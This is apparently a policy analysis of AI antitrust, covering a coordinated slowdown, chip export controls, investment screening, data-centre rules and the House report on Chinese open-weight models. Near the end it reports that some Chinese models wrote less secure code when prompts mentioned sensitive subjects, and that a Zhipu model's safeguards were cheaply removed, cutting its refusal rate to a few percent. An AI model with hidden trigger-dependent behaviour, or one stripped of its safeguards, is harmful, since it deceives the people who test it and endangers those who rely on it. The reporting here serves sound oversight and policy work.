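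On September 29 technology leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a self-regulatory pledge. Companies that restrict output to honour the accord would still need a legal basis, because government encouragement does not make an agreement lawful. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-support scheme by showing that federal officials had known of it and tacitly approved.

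A day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). The agency had opened the inquiry earlier in the year. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) describes it as an examination of risks to consumers, so it is not a cartel case. But Amodei had named METR as an example of an evaluator that could verify a slowdown, and an evaluator under investigation may be more careful about what it arranges between rivals.

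Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one. In October the administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect their business from competitors.

By November, Amodei had turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader measures to pace frontier AI development.

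On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely ones. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to cooperate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.

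The exchange shifted the debate from principles to a specific number that companies could write into a contract. Agreeing on such a number carries more antitrust risk, because developers that set a limit for perplexity would be agreeing on the maximum quality of part of their product, and each would have to show its rivals how close it was to that limit.

### How an American court would judge a slowdown

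American courts usually judge agreements between competitors under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. If the companies then show that it also benefits competition, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would achieve the same benefits. Some agreements are illegal per se, which means courts do not consider their justification. Price-fixing is the standard example, and agreements to restrict output are normally illegal per se too. The Justice Department can prosecute such agreements as crimes, and individuals face up to ten years in prison.

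Felstead expects that a formal pause would risk being treated as illegal per se. Courts make exceptions to per se treatment for unfamiliar arrangements and for products that could not exist without cooperation. In 1984, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because teams must agree on rules to play at all, though it still struck the limits down. AI developers would find it hard to use the cooperation exception, since each already sells models without its rivals' help. The exception for unfamiliar arrangements is more promising, because no court has ruled on a pause triggered by a failed safety test.

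Even under the rule of reason, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a serious obstacle. The society forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that competing on price would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Congress had decided that competition benefits the public, so a trade could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition in its field was unsafe.

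Amodei's argument that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous is close to the engineers' argument, which the Court rejected. The Court did accept that ethical rules can sometimes promote competition. On that basis, developers could defend a common safety test much more easily than a promise to stop training, because the test helps customers compare models. They could also argue that AI threatens people who never bought it, whereas the engineers' clients could pay for better work. Felstead thinks this argument might persuade a court, but a general counsel is unlikely to rely on it.

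Developers that misjudge whether a slowdown is legal could owe large damages. Suppose a court found that an illegal slowdown had made 50 million subscribers overpay by $1 a month for a year. The subscribers' damages would be $600 million, which the Clayton Act triples to $1.8 billion, and they could collect the whole sum from any one of the companies in the agreement.

### Sorting agreements by risk

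Most safety cooperation is much less risky than this. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, surveys the forms it could take and thinks joint testing and incident reports are unlikely to raise serious problems. The ratings below build on his analysis, but those for unreleased models and for a training cap are inferences.

| Agreement | Antitrust risk | What matters most |
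|---|---|---|
| Share reports of safety incidents and near misses | Low | Leaving out prices, customers and release dates |
| Test each other's released models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 | Low | Keeping the exercise to safety |
| Write common safety tests or technical standards | Low to moderate | Letting outsiders take part and companies decide whether to adopt them |
| Pool compute for safety research | Low to moderate | Leaving members free to buy and use their own |
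| Test each other's unreleased models | Moderate | Keeping the results from staff who plan products |
| Appoint one auditor whose findings oblige every member to pause | High | The auditor's independence and fixed, objective triggers |
| Sign a contract to pause together | Very high | Whether a court accepts any safety defence |
| Set a joint cap on training compute or the rate of progress | Very high | The same, but with no failed test to justify it |
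| Set a minimum price to pay for safety work | Illegal per se | No safety motive can save it |

The cases in the middle of the table need the most care, because safety information can also be commercial information. A report that a model helped a tester design a pathogen is useful to every developer. But if it also includes the company's plan to fix the problem and release the model on March 3, rivals can plan around that date. A neutral body could collect the reports, remove dates and customer names, and delay sharing any detail that reveals a product.

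The two high-risk pauses come from a 2023 proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses, and then other developers of similar models do too, until they have investigated and met agreed safety thresholds. If each developer decided independently whether to stop, section 1 of the Sherman Act would hardly apply, because it requires an agreement. But a developer that can't rely on its rivals to stop too has little reason to do so. The terms that would make the scheme work, such as a duty to notify the others and a penalty for cheating, are also a plaintiff's best evidence of an agreement. Having each company contract separately with the same auditor helps somewhat, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.

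### Legal routes to permission

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers can already cooperate more than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is true of research and testing, but most of the existing routes offer little help with a joint pause.

| Route | What it protects | Who supervises it | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of reason | Agreements that help competition more than they harm it | Courts, afterwards | Everything until judgment |
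| Standard-setting body | The body itself, through the rule of reason and single damages if it gives notice | The body's own procedures; the agencies receive notice | The companies that take part |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing, in the same two ways | The agencies receive notice but approve nothing | Limits on sales or on members' other research |
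| Business review letter | The plan described in the request, from a Justice Department that says it does not intend to sue | Justice Department | Suits by customers and states, or a change of mind |
| Defense Production Act voluntary agreement | Actions within an approved agreement, against federal and state antitrust claims | A sponsoring agency, the Attorney General and the FTC | Actions outside the agreement; foreign law |
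| Statutory exemption | Whatever Congress specifies | Whoever Congress names | Foreign law, and state law unless Congress overrides it |
| EU Article 101(3) | Agreements that meet four conditions | Companies judge first; authorities and courts can disagree | Fines and damages if the companies judged wrongly |

Standard-setting suits common tests and reporting formats. The legal protection for it covers the organisation and not its members, so companies can't use it to shield a side agreement. The protection also depends on fair procedures, because companies can otherwise pack a vote to exclude competitors, as happened in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). Makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court allowed a plastic manufacturer's antitrust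 claim. Leading AI developers could similarly vote for a safety standard that no downloadable model can meet, whether or not it makes anyone safer.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and later extended, was meant for joint laboratories. Companies that notify the agencies within 90 days of signing face only single damages if they lose a case. Felstead thinks the Act would cover joint red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and the exchange of technical benchmarks. The Act would not cover a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of members' products. It also generally excludes limits on a member's research outside the venture, and a cap on training would be such a limit. Felstead suggests amending the Act to allow temporary pauses with narrow safety triggers and outside review.

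Business review letters are quicker to arrange than legislation. A company describes its plan, and the Justice Department says that it does not intend to sue, that it might, or that it declines to say. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. In March 2020 the two agencies promised answers within seven days for projects responding to the pandemic. A letter would suit a plan to share incident reports but would do little for a pause, because the Buist plaintiffs could sue anyway. A letter's credibility also depends on who writes it. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took direct control of the department's Antitrust Division in June 2026 without a formal announcement, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*.

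General guidance would reach more companies. Under guidelines in force from 2000 to 2024, the agencies normally did not challenge joint research by competitors if at least three other independent efforts could replace it. A pact among all the leading developers would fail that test, and more clearly so the more developers it included. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and have since asked the public what should replace them. A Lawfare article in March 2026 urged the agencies to promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

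The Defense Production Act offers the strongest existing protection. Under section 708, the President or an agency must find a possible direct threat to national defence, which the Act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. The Attorney General must consult the FTC chairman and find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. Officials attend the meetings and keep a record, and the agreement expires within five years unless the government renews it. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. The threat Amodei fears, that AI agents could take over much of the internet, fits the Act's definition reasonably well.

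But agencies have generally used section 708 to secure supplies, and slowing an industry would be a new use. An agreement under it would also bind only the companies that sign, unlike the Act's compulsory powers. Officials would have to attend the meetings, which is more than Amodei asked of them. That is an advantage, because otherwise the companies would be the only witnesses to what they had agreed. The administration would also have to sponsor the agreement, although it called the companies' request moat-digging.

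Congress could write a special exemption instead. In 2015 it let companies exchange information about cybersecurity threats without antitrust liability. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption, which Felstead supports, for exchanging "information or assistance" to reduce the risks of frontier models. As worded, the draft would protect a warning about a dangerous capability but probably not a promise to stop developing it.

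A law that required developers to stop at a specified threshold would avoid most of these difficulties, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. Felstead calls action by Congress the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. Amodei's November principles also point toward legislation.

The text of European law is more flexible. Article 101(3) permits a restrictive agreement if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary, and does not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. Safety could count as a benefit, especially since AI's customers would share in it. But a joint slowdown by every leading developer would struggle to meet the last condition. Constantin points out that the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in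 2004, and that its only informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors concerns sustainability. The Commission can still issue guidance letters on new questions, and it published two in 2025. Such a letter would not bind a national court, but it would reduce the risk of a fine.

### Whether to grant an exemption

Supporters of an exemption argue that competition law now deters the most useful form of safety cooperation, and that developers cannot achieve the same result by acting separately. A cautious company has reason to avoid even a first meeting about slowing down, because litigation could cost it billions of dollars. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are capable enough to study. If the danger is as large as developers say, a few years of slower progress is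 a small loss by comparison.

But their claim that nobody can slow down alone is too strong. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. The delay was short, since outside testers were publishing the model's scores by October, but OpenAI acted alone and needed no exemption. Evaluators inside each company don't need an exemption either.

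Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing is dangerous but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya went further, writing that Amodei was making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Amodei's first essay gives these critics some support, since he promises in it that developers could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Officials asked to suspend competition would need that argument from someone with less to gain.

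Whether a slowdown entrenches the leaders depends on its design. Suppose the leader's capability is 100 on some scale, a follower's is 80, and both would normally improve by 20% a year. If an agreement halves both rates, they reach 110 and 88 after a year, and the follower is still at 80% of the leader's level. If the agreement instead sets a ceiling of 110, the leader stops there and the follower reaches 96, or 87% of the leader's level. OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human ability is a ceiling. Amodei's "limits on the rate" of progress could preserve the leaders' advantage, depending on whom they bind. Ferguson's suspicion applies much better to a shared limit on the rate than to a ceiling that only the leaders have reached, though leaders could still try to raise the cost of the safety tests for everyone else.

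Antitrust specialists mostly oppose an exemption. *AI & Antitrust*, published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November 2026, asked experts across the political spectrum whether competitors need special protection to slow the release of new capabilities. Respondents most commonly opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance, for example through prompt business review letters. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred regulation in advance, arguing that developers had shown that their incentives would not keep people safe. A third argued that letting the agencies balance safety against competition might conflict with *Professional Engineers* and would invite other social goals into antitrust law. At least one would accept an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination. The Chamber is a business lobby and quotes seven responses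 without names, so the responses are informed opinion, not a survey of the profession.

The experts' caution about Congress has some historical support. Congress gave insurers a broad antitrust exemption in 1945 and did not withdraw it from health insurers until 2021. An AI exemption that lasted as long would still be in force after the emergency that justified it had ended.

Critics prefer government-led talks. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks until Washington takes the lead. In government-led talks, officials could question each developer separately, keep its plans confidential, and publish a rule or a proposed threshold. Rivals would learn the rule without learning one another's release dates, which would remove most of the opportunity for collusion. This approach would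 require officials who understand the models, want to act, and do not use the talks to reward friendly companies.

Developers can do most of what would help without a general exemption from competition law. The agencies should issue guidance now for incident reports, joint tests and standards, and answer specific requests within weeks. A joint pause should require a statute or a section 708 agreement, with officials present, a published trigger, an expiry date and a ceiling that lets trailing developers catch up. The case for letting companies coordinate is stronger if the government refuses to lead despite strong evidence of danger. Even then, Congress should exempt only a specific plan that it has read, and should not let that plan cover prices, customers or release dates.

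## Controlling chips, data centres and foreign ownership

National-security and planning controls determine who may buy advanced chips, who may own part of an AI company and where a data centre may be built. Competition law mostly takes these matters as given. The controls can stop a company from gaining power, but lawmakers designed most of them to deal with foreign rivals or local nuisances. A control can therefore achieve its purpose and still leave the largest domestic companies stronger.

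### Why governments control hardware

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can copy them in minutes, but only a few firms can build the factories needed to make the chips used to train it. A 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, cited in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that compute is unusually easy to govern because authorities can detect it, count it and deny people access to it, and because few firms produce it. A government with authority over one of those firms has some influence over every developer that depends on it.

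The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, whom the same study cites, argue that a state can exploit such a position by cutting rivals off or by watching what passes through. Export licensing does both, since officials can deny someone chips by refusing a licence, and they learn from every application who wants the chips and why.

Large data centres are also hard to hide. The South Dakota Legislature's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) cites a common definition of a "hyperscale" site as one that uses at least 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 American households. Developers need land, power and permits to build one, so local officials usually learn of it long before it opens. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft control most of the world's hyperscale capacity, so rules for these sites apply mostly to these four companies, which can afford lawyers and can often build elsewhere.

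### An export licence, step by step

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers US controls on AI chips. An exporter first checks whether the chip is powerful enough to need a licence. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. For Nvidia's H100, its leading chip of 2023:

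- TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more need a US licence for export to China, as do some less powerful chips with high performance for their area.

The exporter then asks who will use the chip. Exporters need a licence to send most American technology to organisations on BIS's Entity List. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the chip controls also cover subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the subsidiary operates, so a Chinese developer's office in Singapore is covered (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

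Part-ownership is harder to police. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, then suspended the extension that November for a year. China obtained the delay by suspending its new controls on rare earths and agreeing to license exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*.

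Whether a chip export needs a licence also depends on the destination country. Since November 19, 2026, chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand have needed one because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exclusion for qualifying users with American headquarters, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence to equip a data centre outside Kuala Lumpur, while Amazon could equip one there without a licence.

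If the exporter needs a licence, officials decide whether to grant it and on what terms. In January 2026 BIS set conditions for selling chips to China that are roughly on the level of Nvidia's H200, a step below the company's best. According to the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the volume shipped for use in the United States. The exporter must also show that American buyers will get enough chips and that the sale won't take factory capacity from them. These terms protect American developers' supply as well as national security.

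Checking compliance depends on the companies. Under the January conditions, the buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The pre-publication text in the Federal Register also requires a list of remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and five other places. BIS can fine violators up to twice the value of a transaction, a much stronger deterrent than the daily fine for failing to notify a merger. Illegally exporting $150 million of chips, for example, could lead to a $300 million fine.

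### Remote access and the effect on Moonshot

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import an advanced chip could lawfully rent one abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on China listed dependence on foreign cloud computing among China's weaknesses and complained that gaps in policy and enforcement kept the United States from exploiting it.

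The rule of November 19 narrows this gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, and the rule also covers chips whose owner later starts serving such customers.

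The rule regulates the movement and use of chips, so it has less power over a data centre that already has them. Operators that were already supplying Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to an operator that needs new chips every year, but may not be to one that plans to close in two years. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the rule's statements about whether earlier deployments were legal could be challenged. A Chinese developer could still rent slightly less than the threshold from each of several unconnected data centres. This would be adequate for experiments or for serving customers, but awkward for training a frontier model, because the chips must exchange data constantly.

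Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, responded within days by dropping a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Earlier that month, it had reportedly sought access to Nvidia chips through European cloud companies (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). The new control applies worldwide, so moving from Indonesia to Europe would not avoid it.

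*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing. On average, a company's newest model is three months old if it releases every six months, and six months old if it releases yearly. If each release came as close to the frontier as now, Moonshot's average lag would therefore grow by about three months, roughly doubling the lag that Raschka measured in December. The release estimate comes from people close to a company with reason to complain, and Moonshot might find other chips.

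The rule was meant to weaken Chinese developers and probably will. It also weakens a near-frontier competitor to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and those companies' customers had no say in it. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

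### Smuggling and the defence bill

Licences do little if smugglers can deliver the same chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because people outside the smuggling trade know little about its scale.

Individual cases are also disputed. In July 2026 a White House official accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 with banned Nvidia chips and the outputs of American models, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). In November Bloomberg obtained documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China, but Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Such servers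 usually hold eight chips, so the deal would involve about 256, far too few to explain a frontier model by themselves. On December 3 Huang told a Senate hearing that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News.

That day Congress was still considering stricter chip controls for its annual defence bill, but lawmakers wanted President Trump's approval first, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. The defence bill appeals to them because Congress passes one every year, so a provision that would fail alone can pass in a bill that also covers military pay and weapons.

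The GAIN AI Act, proposed in 2025, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of that year's defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final law. Microsoft, which buys these chips, supported the proposal, and Nvidia, which sells them, opposed it. Giving American buyers priority would help universities and start-ups only if someone stopped the largest cloud companies from buying the whole supply.

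The Chip Security Act would instead require exported chips to confirm their location. A chip could do this by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within four milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip must be within about 400 kilometres of the server. If that server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in China. The test would not show who is using the chip remotely, and owners might worry that the same mechanism could later disable it. But the requirement would make smuggling harder without giving American buyers priority, which makes it the better provision for anyone worried about concentration.

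### Screening Gulf money

Chips are expensive, and AI companies get some of the money for them from governments. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX bought into OpenAI and xAI in 2024 and into Anthropic in February 2026. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in both Anthropic and xAI. These investors could gain influence over companies the US government depends on, or learn about technology they might share with others.

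The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which the Treasury chairs, can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. For a smaller stake it must ask two further questions:

- Does the company deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data?
- Does the investor get a seat or observer on the board, access to non-public technical information, or a say in important decisions about those assets?

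If both answers are yes, the committee considers the investor's intentions and ability to do harm, the company's weak points, and the damage that could follow. It can clear the deal, negotiate conditions such as keeping the investor away from technical information, or recommend that the President block it.

A sovereign fund that bought 3% of a developer worth $500 billion would spend $15 billion, but the committee would have no power to review the stake if it carried none of those rights. A $50 million stake with an observer's seat could be reviewable. The test is sensible for espionage, since a shareholder who sees nothing has little to pass on, but it is less suited to influence, which an investor can have without a board seat. Amodei told Anthropic's staff in a 2025 memo, which Wired published, that the prospect of investment in later funding rounds could give Gulf investors some soft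 power.

The November chip rule may have made the committee's first question harder to answer. It abolished the export-control category for model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025. Technology that needs an export licence generally counts as critical, so a developer whose main secret is its weights now has one fewer obvious reason to fall within the committee's powers. The developer may still be covered for other reasons, such as holding health or financial data on over a million people.

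The Gulf states are also customers for chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. OpenAI is a partner in G42's planned data-centre campus, and the same member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family chairs both G42 and MGX. An American developer can thus have a shareholder whose affiliates need American licences to buy chips, and a project of its own that depends on those licences. Officials who examine the share purchase and the chip sale separately could miss this connection, so they should review large transactions with the same foreign group together.

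European rules are broader in some respects. Britain requires investors to notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company in any of 17 sensitive fields, including AI, and ministers can call in smaller stakes for review if they confer material influence. EU lawmakers agreed in December 2025 to make every member state screen investments in AI and other sensitive technology.

Investment screening reduces the power of foreign governments, but not that of founders, American shareholders or cloud companies. If a developer loses a Gulf investor, the most likely replacements include Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia, which already supply its compute. A passive Gulf stake may concentrate power in the industry less than a larger stake for one of these suppliers would. It is therefore usually best to limit an investor's rights and access to information, and to block only investors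 whose government could realistically coerce the company.

### Controls on data centres

Data-centre controls are more promising as a check on concentration because they apply to domestic companies too. But most regulate where and how a company builds, and few limit how much compute one company may own.

| Control | What it can do | Whose power it reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and environmental permits | Stop or change a site | Companies that need new sites | Builders move; owners of existing sites gain |
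| Grid connection | Delay, ration or charge for power | Companies that have not secured power | Early applicants keep their place; some sites generate their own |
| Customer-identity checks | Reveal who rents large amounts of compute | Banned or hidden customers | They miss companies that use their own data centres |
| Critical-infrastructure duties | Require security and incident reports | Operators, slightly | The cost weighs most on small operators |
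| Public compute | Give researchers and small firms another supplier | Cloud companies and leading developers | It is small, and officials choose who gets it |

A 2025 Texas law makes large new users of electricity, generally those needing at least 75 megawatts, pay more of the cost of connecting to the grid and disclose whether they have made duplicate requests elsewhere. It also lets the grid operator cut their supply before households' supply in an emergency. These rules discourage companies from reserving power they may never use, a practice similar to hoarding chips. Regulators could go further and cancel reservations that a company doesn't use by a deadline.

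Banks already check their customers' identities, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies do the same for foreign customers and report when foreigners train very large models. It had not finished the rule when President Biden left office. The November chip rule also puts some pressure on operators to check identities, because they can't count the compute they supply to Chinese-owned companies without knowing who owns their customers. These checks help a government find sanctioned users, but when a frontier developer trains a model in its own data centre, no cloud company is there to report it.

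Critical-infrastructure rules do more to protect data centres than to limit their owners' power. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, cloud and data-centre operators must give an early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Britain classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, mainly so that the government could support them in emergencies. That status could even strengthen the owners, who can argue that they are too important to be allowed to fail.

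Public compute is the only control in the table that adds a competitor. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips and cost £225 million, or about $300 million. At its planned 2026 rate, OpenAI would spend that much on compute in just over two days. Public machines this size can help universities test frontier models and train small ones, but they can't replace a commercial cloud for a company trying to match OpenAI. The EU's planned "gigafactories", with around 100,000 chips each, would come closer to doing so if their operators reserve enough capacity for newcomers.

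### What local votes can restrain

On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on them. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

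Local voters can refuse a rezoning, limit a site's size or make a builder pay for water and power lines. If enough towns do so, building costs rise everywhere and companies must offer communities better terms. A vote also forces a company to defend its plans in public, which federal chip licensing does not. But a town can't decide who owns the compute in the next county, and it can rarely undo a permit already granted.

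State and federal governments can also change the conditions under which towns decide on data centres. Texas stopped approving new data-centre permits in August 2026 at Governor Greg Abbott's request and resumed in November. The freeze affected more than 1,800 projects, many times more than all the local ballots together. Builders were reportedly hurrying to get approval before Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January (Haslam, 2026, *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*). The federal government is considering 35 data-centre-related developments on public land (DCD, *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say*), where local zoning has limited force. A proposed federal change would let regulators issue air-pollution permits without publicising them (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. gov't moves to suppress pushback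 on data centers*), so neighbours might not learn of a project in time to oppose it.

Local bans may also protect the companies that built first. Suppose an established company has 3 gigawatts of data centres, a challenger has half a gigawatt, and each plans to add one gigawatt. If both build, the established company's capacity would fall from six times the challenger's to less than three times. A freeze on both projects would keep it at six times. Voters may still be right to refuse a polluting data centre nearby, but a state that wants to restrain concentration should favour limits on each company's share of new grid capacity over a freeze on all construction.

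### Chinese open-weight models and the House report

Restrictions on Chinese models are the clearest test of whether controls aimed at foreign companies protect leading domestic companies from competition. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products developed using DeepSeek. China objected, according to SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). On November 20 the Republican chairmen of two House committees proposed further restrictions in *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

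The chairmen begin with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. A House committee warned about their equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. AI models could be harder to trace, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. Anysphere, for example, built the flagship model of its Cursor coding tool on a Moonshot model, and the public found out only after an independent developer identified it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog post about the report.

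The most serious concern is a model that passes tests but behaves badly in a particular situation. The chairmen cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. Ordinary testing might never include such a prompt. An AI agent with access to a power company's control systems could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed, and the company that chose the cheaper model would not suffer all of it. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies made that point in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), predicting that companies and utilities would ignore security to save money.

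The chairmen also warn about hacking. An American developer found that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its maker had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Bot Mutiny reports that removing most of the Zhipu model's safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and lowered its refusal rate for harmful requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. This is alarming, but it's a poor reason to stop Airbnb from using a Chinese model for customer service, because criminals can download Zhipu's model whatever American companies do.

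The comparison with Huawei is also weaker on dependence. Airbnb runs Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and nobody in Beijing can switch off a downloaded model. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. DoorDash told the committees that it could move most of its uses to another model almost immediately, although replacing one model built into a larger system might take up to six months. Six months is much less than the years the chairmen fear, at least for a technology company with good engineers. The chairmen's argument is stronger for future versions, because some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, and Beijing has reportedly considered keeping China's best models within the country.

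The report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, a record of the models inside each product, and systematic testing of Chinese models. The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process for the federal ban. This is well short of a general ban, but how far it reaches depends largely on the meaning of "contract work". For a software company with $10 billion in sales and a $5 million federal contract, a rule that covered only the contract would cost little. A rule that covered all of a contractor's business would drive Chinese models out of a large part of the economy.

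Such a broad ban would considerably help the leading American AI companies, because much of OpenRouter's usage goes to Chinese models. Bot Mutiny reports that the best American open model ranked tenth in the comparison the committees used, behind six Chinese ones, so many users would have to switch to a closed model or accept a worse open one. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) says the committees examined whether American policy leaves companies to choose between expensive proprietary American models and cheap Chinese ones. The committees also consulted frontier developers, which know a lot about the risks and would profit from a ban.

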